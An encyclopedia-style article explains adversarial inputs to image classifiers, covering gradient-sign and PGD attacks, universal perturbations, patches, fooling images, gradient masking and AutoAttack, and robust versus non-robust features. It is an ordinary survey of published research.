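# Adversarial inputs that exploit learned priors in neural networks

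## Learned priors, adversarial inputs and random noise

An adversarial input is an input designed to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. Most research uses pictures. A researcher takes a photograph that a neural network labels correctly and changes its colour values by amounts that people barely notice. The network then labels it wrongly, often with near certainty. Random noise of the same size usually leaves the label unchanged. The difference comes largely from the associations between patterns and labels that the network learned during training. A crafted change can make many of these associations favour the same wrong label at once, while the effects of random noise mostly cancel out.

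### Image classifiers and confidence

An image classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers, three per pixel, for red, green and blue. A small picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and one of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has 150,528. The network uses these values to compute a score for each possible label. A last step, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The label with the highest probability is the network's prediction, and that probability is its confidence.

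A network's confidence does not always match its accuracy. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) altered handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard test set, changing each pixel by up to a quarter of the range from black to white. People can still read the altered digits, but the network mislabelled 89.4% of them, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Networks of the same kind label about 99% of the unaltered digits correctly.

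### Adversarial inputs, budgets and transfer

Spammers were evading learned filters by 2004, but Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues began the study of adversarial inputs to deep networks with *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They chose a wrong label for a picture and searched for the smallest change that would make the network give that label. On several networks, they found a hard-to-see change for every picture they tried, and they named the altered pictures "adversarial examples". One figure shows assorted photographs that AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, labelled "ostrich" after such changes.

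The change added to a picture x is called the perturbation and is usually written δ, so the altered picture is x + δ. An attack is targeted if the attacker wants one particular wrong label, as with the ostrich pictures, and untargeted if any wrong label will do. Untargeted attacks are easier, since every successful targeted attack is also a successful untargeted one.

A perturbation budget, ε, caps the size of the change. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the cap applies to each colour value separately, so a budget of 8/255 lets every value move by up to 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Under the ℓ2 norm, the cap applies to the length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared shifts. On a 32-by-32 picture, a change that moves every value by 8/255 has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, well over the ℓ2 budget of 0.5 that researchers often use for pictures of that size. But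 that ℓ2 budget would allow a single colour value to move by half its range, which the ℓ∞ budget forbids.

An adversarial input often works on networks other than the one it was built against, which is called transfer. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues divided the MNIST training digits into two halves and trained small networks on each. They built perturbations against one network and enlarged them to an average size of 0.1, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. A network of a different shape, trained on the same half of the data, misclassified 98% of the altered digits. A network trained only on the other half misclassified 43%. Random noise of the same size produced error rates under 3%, compared with about 2% on clean digits. Without the enlargement, the two networks' error rates on the altered digits were only 26% and 6%, so a perturbation that barely fools its own target may have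 little effect on other networks.

### Adversarial training and robust accuracy

The standard defence is adversarial training. At each step the trainer builds adversarial versions of the training pictures against the network in its current state, keeps the correct labels, and adjusts the network to get the altered pictures right. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this as a contest between two optimisers:

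min over θ of the average of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ is the network's weights, y is the correct label, and S is the set of changes that the budget allows. The loss L grows as the network gives the correct label less probability. The inner maximum is the highest loss the attacker can cause with an allowed change, and the trainer adjusts the weights to minimize this worst-case loss. If the trainer could drive it close to zero, no allowed change would fool the network. In practice the trainer has only an approximate attack to train against, so the guarantee depends on how close that attack comes to the worst case.

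A network trained this way is a robust network. Its robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that it still labels correctly under the strongest attacks tried within a given budget, so a better attack can later lower the figure. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) describes how new attacks broke a batch of defences shortly after a major machine-learning conference accepted them in 2018. Those defences had hidden the information that attackers normally use without fixing the weakness.

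Robust accuracy has improved slowly since then. On CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes such as cats, trucks and ships, Mądry and colleagues reached 46% at a budget of 8/255. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reached 74%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 98 robust networks from a public leaderboard, none published after 2024, and the best reached 75.28%. That network labels 93.6% of unaltered pictures correctly, so an attacker can overturn about a fifth of its right answers. Its robustness also comes with lower accuracy on unaltered pictures, since the best network without adversarial training labels 99.5% of them correctly.

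A robust accuracy of 100% may not be the right goal. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves to many training runs and predicted that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 would level off near 90%, however much computing power was used. They also showed attacked pictures to people, in what they call a small-scale study, and estimated that human accuracy levels off at about 90% too. In roughly one case in ten, the attack had changed the picture so much that the original label no longer fitted. The numerical limit on an attack's changes is meant to ensure that the picture still shows the same thing, but on pictures this small it sometimes fails to.

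### Three meanings of "prior"

A learned prior, in the broad sense, is an expectation about the world or about labels that a system picks up from past data and applies to new inputs. The term covers at least three things that behave differently.

In Bayesian statistics, a prior is the set of probabilities that an observer gives to the possible states of the world before making an observation. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each state by its likelihood, which is the probability of the observation if the world were in that state. It then rescales the products to add up to 1, which gives the observer's updated probabilities. Someone who sees a blurred grey animal in a city park decides it is a dog rather than a wolf, even if the shape fits both equally well, because wolves are rare there. The prior and the likelihood can each change without the other.

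Priors in this sense appear mainly in the study of human perception, where researchers use them to explain illusions, which are systematic differences between what an observer perceives and what is physically there. In the checker shadow illusion, which the vision scientist Edward Adelson published in 1995, two squares of a checkerboard are the same shade of grey, but the one in shadow looks clearly lighter.

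The learned priors of an ordinary image classifier are the associations between patterns and labels that it acquires in training. They are priors only in a loose sense, in that they come from past data and determine how the network responds to a new picture. Szegedy and colleagues describe the classifier's output as the distribution of the label given the input. Bayes' rule would compute that distribution from a separate prior and likelihood, but training fits it directly. The associations are mixed up with how common each label was in the training data, and nobody can extract a table of prior probabilities from the weights and replace it with another.

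A language model, which predicts text from the text before it, also learns the usual answers to questions. Given "How many legs does a dog have?", it puts most of its probability on "four". This expectation can cause errors if the model also accepts images and is shown a dog with five legs. Because the model has the expectation before it receives the image, the expectation is closer to a Bayesian prior than a classifier's associations are. However, the model's design does not require it to weigh the expectation against the image by Bayes' rule.

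Different experiments give evidence about different kinds of learned prior. Experiments with small perturbations of photographs concern a classifier's associations, studies of human illusions concern Bayesian priors, and studies of models that take images and reply in text concern the answer a model usually gives. A finding about one kind does not extend to the others without further argument.

### Why a crafted change outweighs noise

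Szegedy and colleagues compared adversarial perturbations with random noise in their first paper. Perturbations with an average size of about 0.06 reduced a network's accuracy on MNIST digits to zero. Random noise with a size of 1, about sixteen times larger, made the digits hardly readable, but the network still labeled about half of them correctly.

A simple classifier is enough to produce this gap. Suppose it multiplies each of the n colour values by a learned weight and adds the results to get a score, w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ. It assigns one label if the score is high and the other if it is low. The weights are learned associations in their simplest form, since each one sets how strongly brightness at one spot counts for or against a label.

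Now let every colour value move by ε, either up or down. If a coin toss decides each direction, the shifts mostly cancel. The average effect on the score is zero, and its typical size (the standard deviation) is

ε × √(w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²) = ε‖w‖₂.

An attacker who knows the weights can do much better by raising each value whose weight is positive and lowering each value whose weight is negative, or the reverse to push the score down. Then nothing cancels, and the score moves by

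ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε‖w‖₁.

No other change within the same ℓ∞ budget moves the score further. If all the weights are equal in size, the crafted change moves the score √n times as far as a typical random one, where n is the number of input values. That factor is about 55 for a picture with 3,072 colour values and about 388 for one with 150,528.

In a hypothetical example, a classifier has 3,072 weights, each of size 0.05, the budget is 8/255, and a picture has a score of 2, which the logistic function converts to 88% confidence in the right label. Coin-toss noise typically moves the score by 0.09, which keeps confidence between about 87% and 89%. The crafted change lowers the score by 4.8, to −2.8, and the classifier now gives the wrong label with 94% confidence. Noise would have to land 23 standard deviations from its average to bring the score to zero, where the classifier is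 undecided.

The factor of √n depends on the weights being equal. If they are normally distributed around zero, the ratio is still about 0.8√n. If only one weight is nonzero, the ratio is 1, and a crafted perturbation does no better than random noise that happens to have the right sign. So the attacker's advantage comes from combining many associations that each have little effect alone.

Goodfellow and colleagues, who proposed this explanation, tested it on a linear classifier that distinguished threes from sevens. The classifier mislabelled 1.6% of ordinary digits, and 99% after a matched-sign change of 0.25 per pixel. They remark that, to a person, the pattern of signs appears unrelated to threes and sevens. They also trained deeper networks on digits with random noise added, to see whether this would protect them against crafted changes. Those networks still mislabelled between 86% and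 90% of the crafted digits, about as many as a network without such training. Adversarial training cut the figure to 17.9%.

The gap also appears under the ℓ2 norm, when a crafted direction is compared with a random one. In an example from *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015), a linear classifier with 2,500 inputs tolerates random noise at least 15 times larger than the crafted change that fools it. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard extended the result to non-linear classifiers in *Robustness of classifiers* (2016). They proved that if the boundary between two labels is nearly flat near the picture, random noise must be about √d times as long as the smallest crafted change to fool the classifier, where d is the number of inputs. For the large photographs in their tests, this factor is about 400.

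Their main measurements concern an intermediate case, in which the attacker may search only within a random subspace, meaning a limited set of randomly chosen directions. With one direction for every hundred input dimensions, the theory predicts that the smallest change that fools the network will be 10 times as large as in an unrestricted search. On four networks, the measured averages were 4 to 10% above the prediction. An attacker can therefore search only a small set of random directions and still fool the network with a small perturbation.

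A deep network has no single list of weights, so attack methods use the gradient near a given picture instead (the rate at which the score changes with each colour value). How far the linear account then holds is open to dispute. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested it by tracing a network's output along straight lines away from a picture. If the linear account were exactly true, the picture and its adversarial version would lie on the same straight stretch of the function. They did not, and the output bent more often along the crafted direction than along a random one. This counts against the linear calculation as a full explanation of deep networks. It does not contradict the result of Fawzi and colleagues, which requires only that the boundary have little overall curvature, because a surface made of many small facets can meet that condition.

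## How adversarial inputs are constructed

Methods for building adversarial inputs differ mainly in how much the attacker needs to know about the network. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's weights and can calculate how each colour value affects the output. In a black-box attack, the attacker has at most the network's outputs and has to work by trial and error or use another network as a stand-in.

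### The gradient sign method

Goodfellow and colleagues published the simplest white-box method in 2014, the fast gradient sign method. It reuses a calculation from training. To train a network, a computer works out how the loss changes with each weight, then adjusts the weights to lower it. The attacker leaves the weights alone and works out how the loss changes with each colour value of the picture. Every value then moves by ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

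x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The sign function keeps only whether each entry of the gradient ∇ₓL is positive or negative. A targeted attack replaces the correct label y with the target label t and subtracts the step to lower the loss for t. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) gives both formulas. Each version computes the gradient only once, so the method takes very little computation.

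A linear model with two classes and four inputs is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose its weights are w = (2, −3, 1, −1) and the picture has four pixels, x = (0.6, 0.2, 0.9, 0.4), on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. The score is

2 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.9 − 1 × 0.4 = 1.1,

which the logistic function converts to a probability p of 0.75 for the correct label. The loss is −log p, and its gradient with respect to the picture is (p − 1)w:

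(0.75 − 1) × (2, −3, 1, −1) = (−0.50, 0.75, −0.25, 0.25).

The signs are minus, plus, minus, plus. With a budget of 0.2, the altered picture is (0.4, 0.4, 0.7, 0.6). Its score is −0.3 and the probability of the correct label falls to 0.43, so the model gives the other label. Of the 16 ways to move all four values up or down by 0.2, only this one changes the model's answer.

With thousands of inputs instead of four, much smaller shifts are enough because the advantage over noise grows as √n. Wiyatno and colleagues describe a variant that follows the gradient itself instead of its signs. In the example, this variant would move the second pixel three times as far as the third, which makes better use of an ℓ2 budget.

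The best-known example starts with a photograph of a panda, which GoogLeNet, a leading image network of 2014, labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. Goodfellow and colleagues applied one gradient sign step of 0.007, about the smallest difference an ordinary 8-bit image file can record, and the network then labelled the image "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. The two images look identical, and the change looks like coloured static when amplified enough to see. It works through many weak associations between fine pixel patterns and labels, none of which corresponds to anything a person would recognise as part of a gibbon.

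A single gradient step makes poor use of a large budget. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) cites error rates of about 63 to 69% on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, for budgets from 2 to 32 on the 255-level pixel scale. A budget sixteen times larger gained the attacker little, probably because the gradient describes the network's behaviour only near the original picture, and a long step in a fixed direction soon leaves that region. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) notes that the method was designed for speed and should not be expected to find the smallest possible change.

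### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps and recalculates the gradient after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)))

Here α is the step size, and Π is the projection that enforces the budget. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the projection clips each value so that it differs from the original by no more than the budget. For example, if a colour value began at 100 and the budget is 8, a step that takes it to 110 is clipped to 108. The attack usually starts from a random point within the budget, and the attacker can repeat it from several starting points and keep the most damaging result.

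Mądry and colleagues made projected gradient descent (PGD) the standard attack in 2017. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network labelled 87.3% of unaltered pictures correctly. When attacks could change each pixel value by at most 8/255, its accuracy was 56.1% under the gradient sign method, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. The network and the limit were the same each time, so the ten-point spread comes from how well each attack searched for changes that cause errors.

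Mądry and colleagues ran PGD on a handful of pictures, starting from 100,000 random points for each. The runs ended at many different altered pictures but reached similar losses, so the extra searching helped little. The researchers conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD, and that a network trained to withstand PGD would also withstand other such attacks. Networks trained against the one-step method at large budgets learned to classify that method's narrow range of altered pictures correctly but had no robustness against PGD.

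PGD relies on the same fine-grained associations as the gradient sign method, and against an ordinary network its changes also look like noise.

### Universal perturbations

The methods so far compute a new change for every picture. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, showed that one fixed change can fool a network on most pictures. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) states the two conditions that such a change v has to meet:

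‖v‖ₚ ≤ ξ and P(k(x + v) ≠ k(x)) ≥ 1 − δ

Here k(x) is the network's label for picture x. The first condition limits the size of v to ξ. The second requires v to change the label on at least a fraction 1 − δ of all pictures, so δ = 0.2 means a success rate of at least 80%.

To build v, the attacker starts from zero and works through a sample of pictures. For each picture whose label v does not yet change, the attacker finds the smallest addition to v that pushes the picture into another class, adds it, and shrinks the total back to the permitted size. After a few passes through the sample, v changes the labels of most pictures in it and of most new ones. The attacker needs the network's weights to build v, but can then add it to any picture without further calculation. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* reports a success rate of about 80% or more for changes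 whose norm is about 4% of the picture's.

A single perturbation can work on very different pictures only if the boundaries between labels have similar orientations around them, as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues concluded. They also found that their perturbations transferred well between networks. A universal perturbation therefore uses associations that hold for the network as a whole, while PGD can also use quirks of the boundary near one picture.

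Universal perturbations look more like texture than noise. *Frequency-Tuned Universal Adversarial Attacks* (2020) built them separately from coarse, medium and fine patterns. The coarse ones appeared as patches of false colour, the medium ones contained many spirals, and the fine ones were sparser but locally intense. Perturbations that combined all three patterns fooled the network most often.

### Patches and printed objects

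A patch attack drops the requirement that the change be hard to see. The attacker picks a small region of the picture and may put any colours there, while the rest stays as it was. To make a patch that works outside the computer, the attacker has to allow for changes in position, size, angle and lighting. The usual solution is to average the gradient over many random combinations of these, so that the design improves across all of them at once:

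max over patch p of the average over x and T of log P(t | x with T(p) pasted in)

Here t is the target label and T is a random change of position, size and angle. In 2017, Tom Brown and colleagues at Google averaged over such changes to design a printed sticker that made image classifiers output "toaster" when the sticker was placed beside a banana. The same averaging works for solid objects. Anish Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle with a surface pattern that made a classifier label it a rifle from most angles.

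Patch attacks exploit the fact that a classifier has to assign one label to the whole picture. A patch added to a picture of a banana can cause the network to label it a toaster by containing more of the patterns the network associates with toasters than a real toaster would. In this case, the patch looks like a shiny, distorted toaster.

Visible patterns can also fool a model without being optimised against it. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 image models with six kinds of altered picture. Two of these were semi-transparent geometric masks, and others were everyday corruptions and artistic renderings. Averaged over the six kinds, the most resistant model, DINOv2-G, misclassified 10.3% of the pictures it had labelled correctly before they were altered. Failure rates fell by about 13 percentage points for each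 tenfold increase in model size and by about 3 points for each tenfold increase in training data, but the models with more data also tended to be larger, which makes the two effects hard to separate.

Six people shown the masked pictures still named more than 93% of them correctly at every opacity level. Zimmerli and colleagues also retrained a network on masked pictures. This made it robust to masks of other shapes but not to masks in new colours, so it had learned to ignore the colours used in retraining more than to ignore masks in general.

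### Fooling images

A fooling image has no original. The attacker looks for any picture at all that the network assigns to a chosen label with high confidence, and the usual budget does not apply:

x* = the picture x that maximises P(t | x)

*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) describes two ways to construct pictures that people could not recognise but that networks of the time labelled with 99.99% confidence. Gradient ascent, which needs the network's weights, changes a picture step by step to raise the probability of a target label. An evolutionary algorithm needs only the network's confidence. It makes random changes to a population of pictures and keeps those that score highest for some label. Some of the resulting pictures looked like television static, one of which the network labelled a lion. Others were regular patterns with a feature or two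 of the target, such as yellow and black stripes for a school bus.

An ordinary classifier learns which label fits a given picture, but not how probable the picture is. Its softmax divides all the probability among the available labels, so it can't output "none of these". If a pattern counts strongly for "school bus" and against every other label, confidence rises to nearly 100%, even if the picture contains no bus and resembles nothing in the training data. Without a prior over pictures, the classifier can't reject static as an unlikely photograph, as a Bayesian observer with such a prior could.

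### Attacks without the weights

An attacker without access to the weights can send images to the target system, record its outputs, and train a substitute network to reproduce them. The attacker then runs PGD against the substitute and submits the resulting images to the target. An attacker who knows roughly what data the target was trained on may not need to query it to train the substitute, because networks trained on similar data share many associations.

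Results from Mądry and colleagues indicate roughly how much depends on that overlap. They attacked their robust CIFAR-10 network with seven-step PGD, using gradients from three sources.

| Network that supplied the gradients | Accuracy of the robust network |
|---|---|
| The robust network itself | 50.0% |
| A separate copy, adversarially trained in the same way | 64.2% |
| A separate copy, trained only on ordinary pictures | 86.0% |
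| No attack | 87.3% |

Perturbations built against the ordinarily trained copy had almost no effect on the target, because adversarial training had largely removed the associations they relied on. The adversarially trained copy shared some of the target's remaining weaknesses, so perturbations built against it did more than half the damage of a direct attack.

Goodfellow and colleagues had found a different pattern in 2014. Their adversarially trained digit network misclassified 17.9% of digits when the perturbations came from its own gradients, but 19.6% when they came from the original network. Perturbations from another network should not work better than those from the target's own gradients. When they do, the target's gradients have probably become a poor guide to its behaviour, and an attack that uses them underestimates how vulnerable the network is.

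Other black-box attacks need no second network. Square Attack, for example, makes random changes to the picture, checks the target network's scores after each change, and keeps the change if it moves them closer to a wrong answer. It needs thousands of queries per picture but no gradient, so defences that only disrupt gradients do not stop it.

### Search inside an image generator

A limit on pixel changes rules out most of the ways in which a photograph can change and still show the same thing, such as a different wall colour or a change in the light. An image generator lets the attacker explore such changes. The generator has learned from a large collection of pictures how to turn a list of numbers z, the latent code, into a natural-looking picture G(z). The attacker adjusts the code instead of the pixels:

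max over z of L(θ, G(z), y), with z close to the starting code z₀

A small change in the generator's input z can alter the lighting, texture or pose across the whole picture, and the number of altered pixels does not matter. An attacker who has the weights of both the classifier and the generator can backpropagate through the classifier and then the generator to compute the gradient with respect to z. Without both sets of weights, the attacker can try random changes to z instead.

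This method involves two learned priors, the generator's and the classifier's. The generator's prior is over natural-looking pictures, and it is fairly close to a prior in the Bayesian sense because it concerns what pictures are like before anyone has labelled them. The attacker uses it to avoid static and other implausible pictures, and searches for a picture that could pass for a photograph but that the classifier's learned associations lead it to label implausibly. A fooling image, by contrast, is an implausible picture that the classifier labels confidently.

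Without a pixel limit, changing the code may change the object itself. If a picture of a cat turns into a picture of a dog, "dog" is the correct answer. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines these "unrestricted" adversarial examples partly by human judgement. People must give the altered picture the same label as the original, the network must classify the original correctly but not the altered picture, and people must rate the altered picture as hardly more modified than an untouched one.

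Existing attacks have trouble meeting the last condition. Fazlija and colleagues showed altered and unaltered photographs to 346 people screened for colour blindness. They tested three attacks that change colours and three that use diffusion models, the type of generator behind most current image tools. None of the six met the researchers' standard for changes that people do not notice. A diffusion model's prior keeps pictures closer to natural ones than random pixel changes would, but it does not guarantee that a person will find them convincing.

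### Perturbations matched to the picture's own frequencies

An attacker can also make a change look natural by keeping a pixel budget and giving the perturbation the same mix of coarse and fine detail as the picture. A picture of a smooth wall contains mostly slow changes in brightness, or low spatial frequencies, while a picture of gravel contains many rapid ones. Ordinary PGD noise adds fine grain to the smooth wall, which people may notice and a filter can detect.

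Masatomo Yoshida and Masahiro Okuda published a method of this kind, IFAP (Input-Frequency Adaptive Adversarial Perturbation), in December 2025. Doshisha University's *Stress-Testing AI Vision Systems* (2026) describes how it works. The attacker first computes a perturbation from the network's gradients, then splits it into frequencies with a discrete cosine transform, which is also used in JPEG compression. The method adjusts the strength of each frequency to follow the spectrum of the target picture, whereas earlier methods used a fixed band of frequencies for every picture. An IFAP perturbation should therefore look like grain in a picture of gravel and like faint shading in a picture of a smooth wall.

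According to the university, IFAP pictures were closer to their originals in structure and texture than those of earlier methods, still fooled a wide range of networks, and remained more effective after JPEG compression and blurring. The evidence that they look natural comes from similarity measures. One of these, devised by Yoshida and Okuda, compares the frequency profile of the noise with that of the picture. The method adjusts this same property, so a high score is unsurprising. Fazlija and colleagues note that automatic measures predict human judgements poorly, so a viewing test would be better evidence.

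IFAP depends on networks having associations it can exploit at whatever frequencies an image contains. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) provides evidence of this in vision-language models, which take images and text and reply in text. It tested PGD on 400 samples with a budget of 8/255, restricting the changes to either low or high frequencies. The attack succeeded on 79% of samples with low frequencies and 82% with high ones. Both attacks used the model's own gradients, so these rates do not apply to attacks on commercial systems whose weights are secret.

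### Why weak attacks overstate robustness

An attack can fail because no adversarial version exists within the allowed perturbation, or because one exists and the search missed it. Both cases count equally toward robust accuracy, so a defence that only makes the search harder will appear to work.

The four-pixel model from earlier shows how easily this happens. Multiplying all its weights by 100 leaves the sign of every score unchanged, so the model gives the same labels as before and is exactly as easy to fool. But the picture's score is now 110, and the probability of the correct label is so close to 1 that a computer rounds it to exactly 1. The gradient (p − 1)w is then computed as zero for every pixel. The gradient sign method leaves the picture unchanged, PGD has no direction to follow, and the model appears perfectly robust.

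Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that a published defence hid the gradients that PGD relies on. PGD hardly worked against it at first, but worked well once they divided the network's scores by a constant, which doesn't change its predictions. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2018) describes two other ways defences hide gradients. Some include a step that has no usable gradient, and others add randomness to make the attacker's gradient estimates wrong.

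Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning for each new defence. A model counts as robust on an image only if all four attacks fail.

Two of them are versions of PGD that choose their own step size. They begin with steps of twice the budget and halve the step when progress stalls, restarting from the best point so far. The first version maximises the usual loss. The second uses a ratio of score differences:

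−(z_y − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

Here z_y is the score of the correct label. Multiplying every score by 100 multiplies the top and bottom of this fraction equally, so the trick from the four-pixel example has no effect. AutoAttack uses this fraction, with a slightly different denominator, to target nine wrong labels in turn. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change to the input that changes the predicted class, and the fourth is Square Attack.

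The new ratio loss improved PGD more than automatic step sizes did. Across 43 defended networks, average accuracy was 54.8% under the best fixed-step version of PGD with the usual loss. Automatic step sizes alone lowered it to 54.0%, and adding the ratio loss lowered it to 48.5%.

Croce and Hein's results on three CIFAR-10 networks show why using several different attacks is useful. Each figure is the percentage of pictures the network still labelled correctly.

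| Defence | No attack | PGD, usual loss | PGD, ratio loss | Square Attack | All four attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, 2017 version | 87.1 | 44.8 | 44.3 | 53.1 | 44.0 |
| Neural level sets | 81.3 | 79.7 | 41.2 | 48.0 | 40.2 |
| k-winners-take-all | 79.3 | 40.0 | 32.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 |

On the adversarially trained network, the gradient attacks give similar results and random search is weaker, as expected if the gradients are reliable. On the second network, PGD with the usual loss barely works. On the third, random search beats both gradient attacks, which suggests that its gradients are unreliable. AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one of 49 networks. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 of them, and one network fell from a reported 64% to zero.

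*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) notes that AutoAttack is still the standard test. Plain PGD still overestimates robustness, even for adversarially trained networks. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports that eleven of its ImageNet networks were 2.3 to 6.0 percentage points more accurate under 100 steps of PGD than under AutoAttack. The difference is enough to change a ranking, as one network led another by 48.4% to 46.0% under PGD but trailed it by 42.4% to 43.1% under AutoAttack.

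AutoAttack can also miss adversarial inputs. RobustBench, the leaderboard that Bunzel used, lists AutoAttack results next to the lowest accuracy that any known attack has achieved. Bunzel's top figure of 75.28% is an AutoAttack result for MeanSparse, which adds an operation to the network of Bartoldson and colleagues. That operation hampers the gradient calculation, and when attackers replaced it with a smooth approximation, accuracy fell to 73.10%. The original network scores 73.71%, so the apparent gain came from making adversarial inputs harder to find, not from greater resistance to them. Another entry fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when attackers transferred perturbations from the network it was based on, and the accuracy of k-winners-take-all has since fallen from 18.5% to 7.4%.

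The network of Bartoldson and colleagues ranked first in an April 2026 copy of the CIFAR-10 list when networks were compared by their lowest known accuracy under attack. An ordinary network on the same list labels 94.78% of unaltered pictures correctly and 0% under attack. Robust networks are less accurate under attack when there are more classes to confuse. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes and the same budget of 8/255, the leading network on RobustBench labels 42.66% of pictures correctly under attack. On ImageNet, with a thousand classes and half that budget, Bunzel found that 30 robust networks averaged 46.7%.

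## Experiments that alter the training data or the test image

A successful attack shows that a small change can overturn a network's answer, but it doesn't show why the change worked. The attacker may have exploited a quirk of the network that corresponds to nothing in real photographs. Or the network may have learned a faint pattern that really is more common in photographs of cats than in photographs of dogs, and the attacker has copied that pattern onto a dog. Robust accuracy doesn't distinguish these cases, so researchers have trained new networks on altered pictures to see what they learn from the alterations. They have also removed or transplanted parts of test pictures to see which parts an answer depends on.

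### Useful features and robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that much of the vulnerability comes from patterns that really do predict the label. They define a feature as any function f that turns a picture into a number, such as a measure of how furry the picture looks, and rescale it to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With two labels, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

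average of y · f(x) ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if it still correlates with the label after an attacker has made the most damaging change in the permitted set Δ:

average of [ min over δ in Δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A useful, non-robust feature helps classify ordinary pictures, but an attacker can reverse its correlation with the label.

For example, suppose a classifier has two independent, normally distributed measurements of each picture. One averages +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1 within each class. The other averages +0.1 for cats and −0.1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Either measurement alone correctly identifies 84% of the animals, and after rescaling both have a usefulness of 0.71. If an attacker can shift either measurement by 0.2, the usefulness of the large one falls to 0.57, while that of the small one falls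 to −0.71, which means it now indicates the wrong animal as strongly as it used to indicate the right one.

The most accurate classifier uses both measurements. It gives the small one ten times the weight of the large one, to make up for its smaller scale, and labels 92% of ordinary pictures correctly. A change with an ℓ2 length of 0.2 cuts its accuracy to 50%. A classifier that uses only the large measurement labels just 84% of ordinary pictures correctly, but its accuracy under the same attack is 79%. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy on unaltered pictures, so it does not favour this second classifier.

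Ilyas and colleagues analysed the general version of this example mathematically. They showed that adversarial training makes a classifier treat the fragile measurements as noisier than they are, so it gives them less weight. They describe this as imposing a prior on the features. The trainer sets that prior by choosing the budget, so it differs from the priors that a network learns from its data.

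### Training on robust features alone

If non-robust features cause the vulnerability, ordinary training on pictures without them should produce a robust network. Nobody can list a network's features and delete the non-robust ones, so Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network as a filter. For each training picture x, they picked another training picture at random and changed it step by step until the robust network's last internal layer produced almost the same output for it as for x. They then gave the changed picture x's label. Whatever remained of the starting picture was unrelated to that label, so the useful information came mainly from features that the robust network relied on.

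They trained new networks on these pictures in the ordinary way and tested them on unmodified and attacked CIFAR-10 photographs. For comparison, they built a set of pictures using an ordinary network as the filter. The figures are the percentages of photographs labelled correctly, and the attack budgets are measured in the ℓ2 norm.

| Training | No attack | Budget 0.25 | Budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
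| Ordinary, on the original photographs | 95.3 | 4.5 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial, on the original photographs | 90.8 | 82.5 | 70.9 |
| Ordinary, on pictures made with the robust network | 85.4 | 48.2 | 21.9 |
| Ordinary, on pictures made with the ordinary network | 87.7 | 0.8 | 0.0 |

Changing only the training images raised accuracy under adversarial attack from below 5% to 48% at the smaller perturbation budget. Vulnerability therefore depends partly on the data and is not an inevitable result of ordinary training. The results were the same when the new network had a different architecture from the network used to filter the images, so the images did not simply encode the first network's weights.

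The effect shrinks against stronger attacks. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with ℓ∞ budgets. Their network kept 42.2% accuracy at 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255, where an adversarially trained network kept 61.6%. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) also found that such networks had little robustness when tested with AutoAttack.

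To find out why, Crawford and colleagues used their new network as the filter for another round of pictures. These resembled the pictures made with an ordinary network much more than those made with a robust one, so ordinary training had brought non-robust features back. Their explanation is that robust features are partly built out of non-robust ones, so pictures that contain robust features also contain non-robust ones, and a new network can learn either. Training on the filtered pictures shows that the data affects robustness, but the filtering does not cleanly separate the two kinds of feature.

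### Learning from mislabelled pictures

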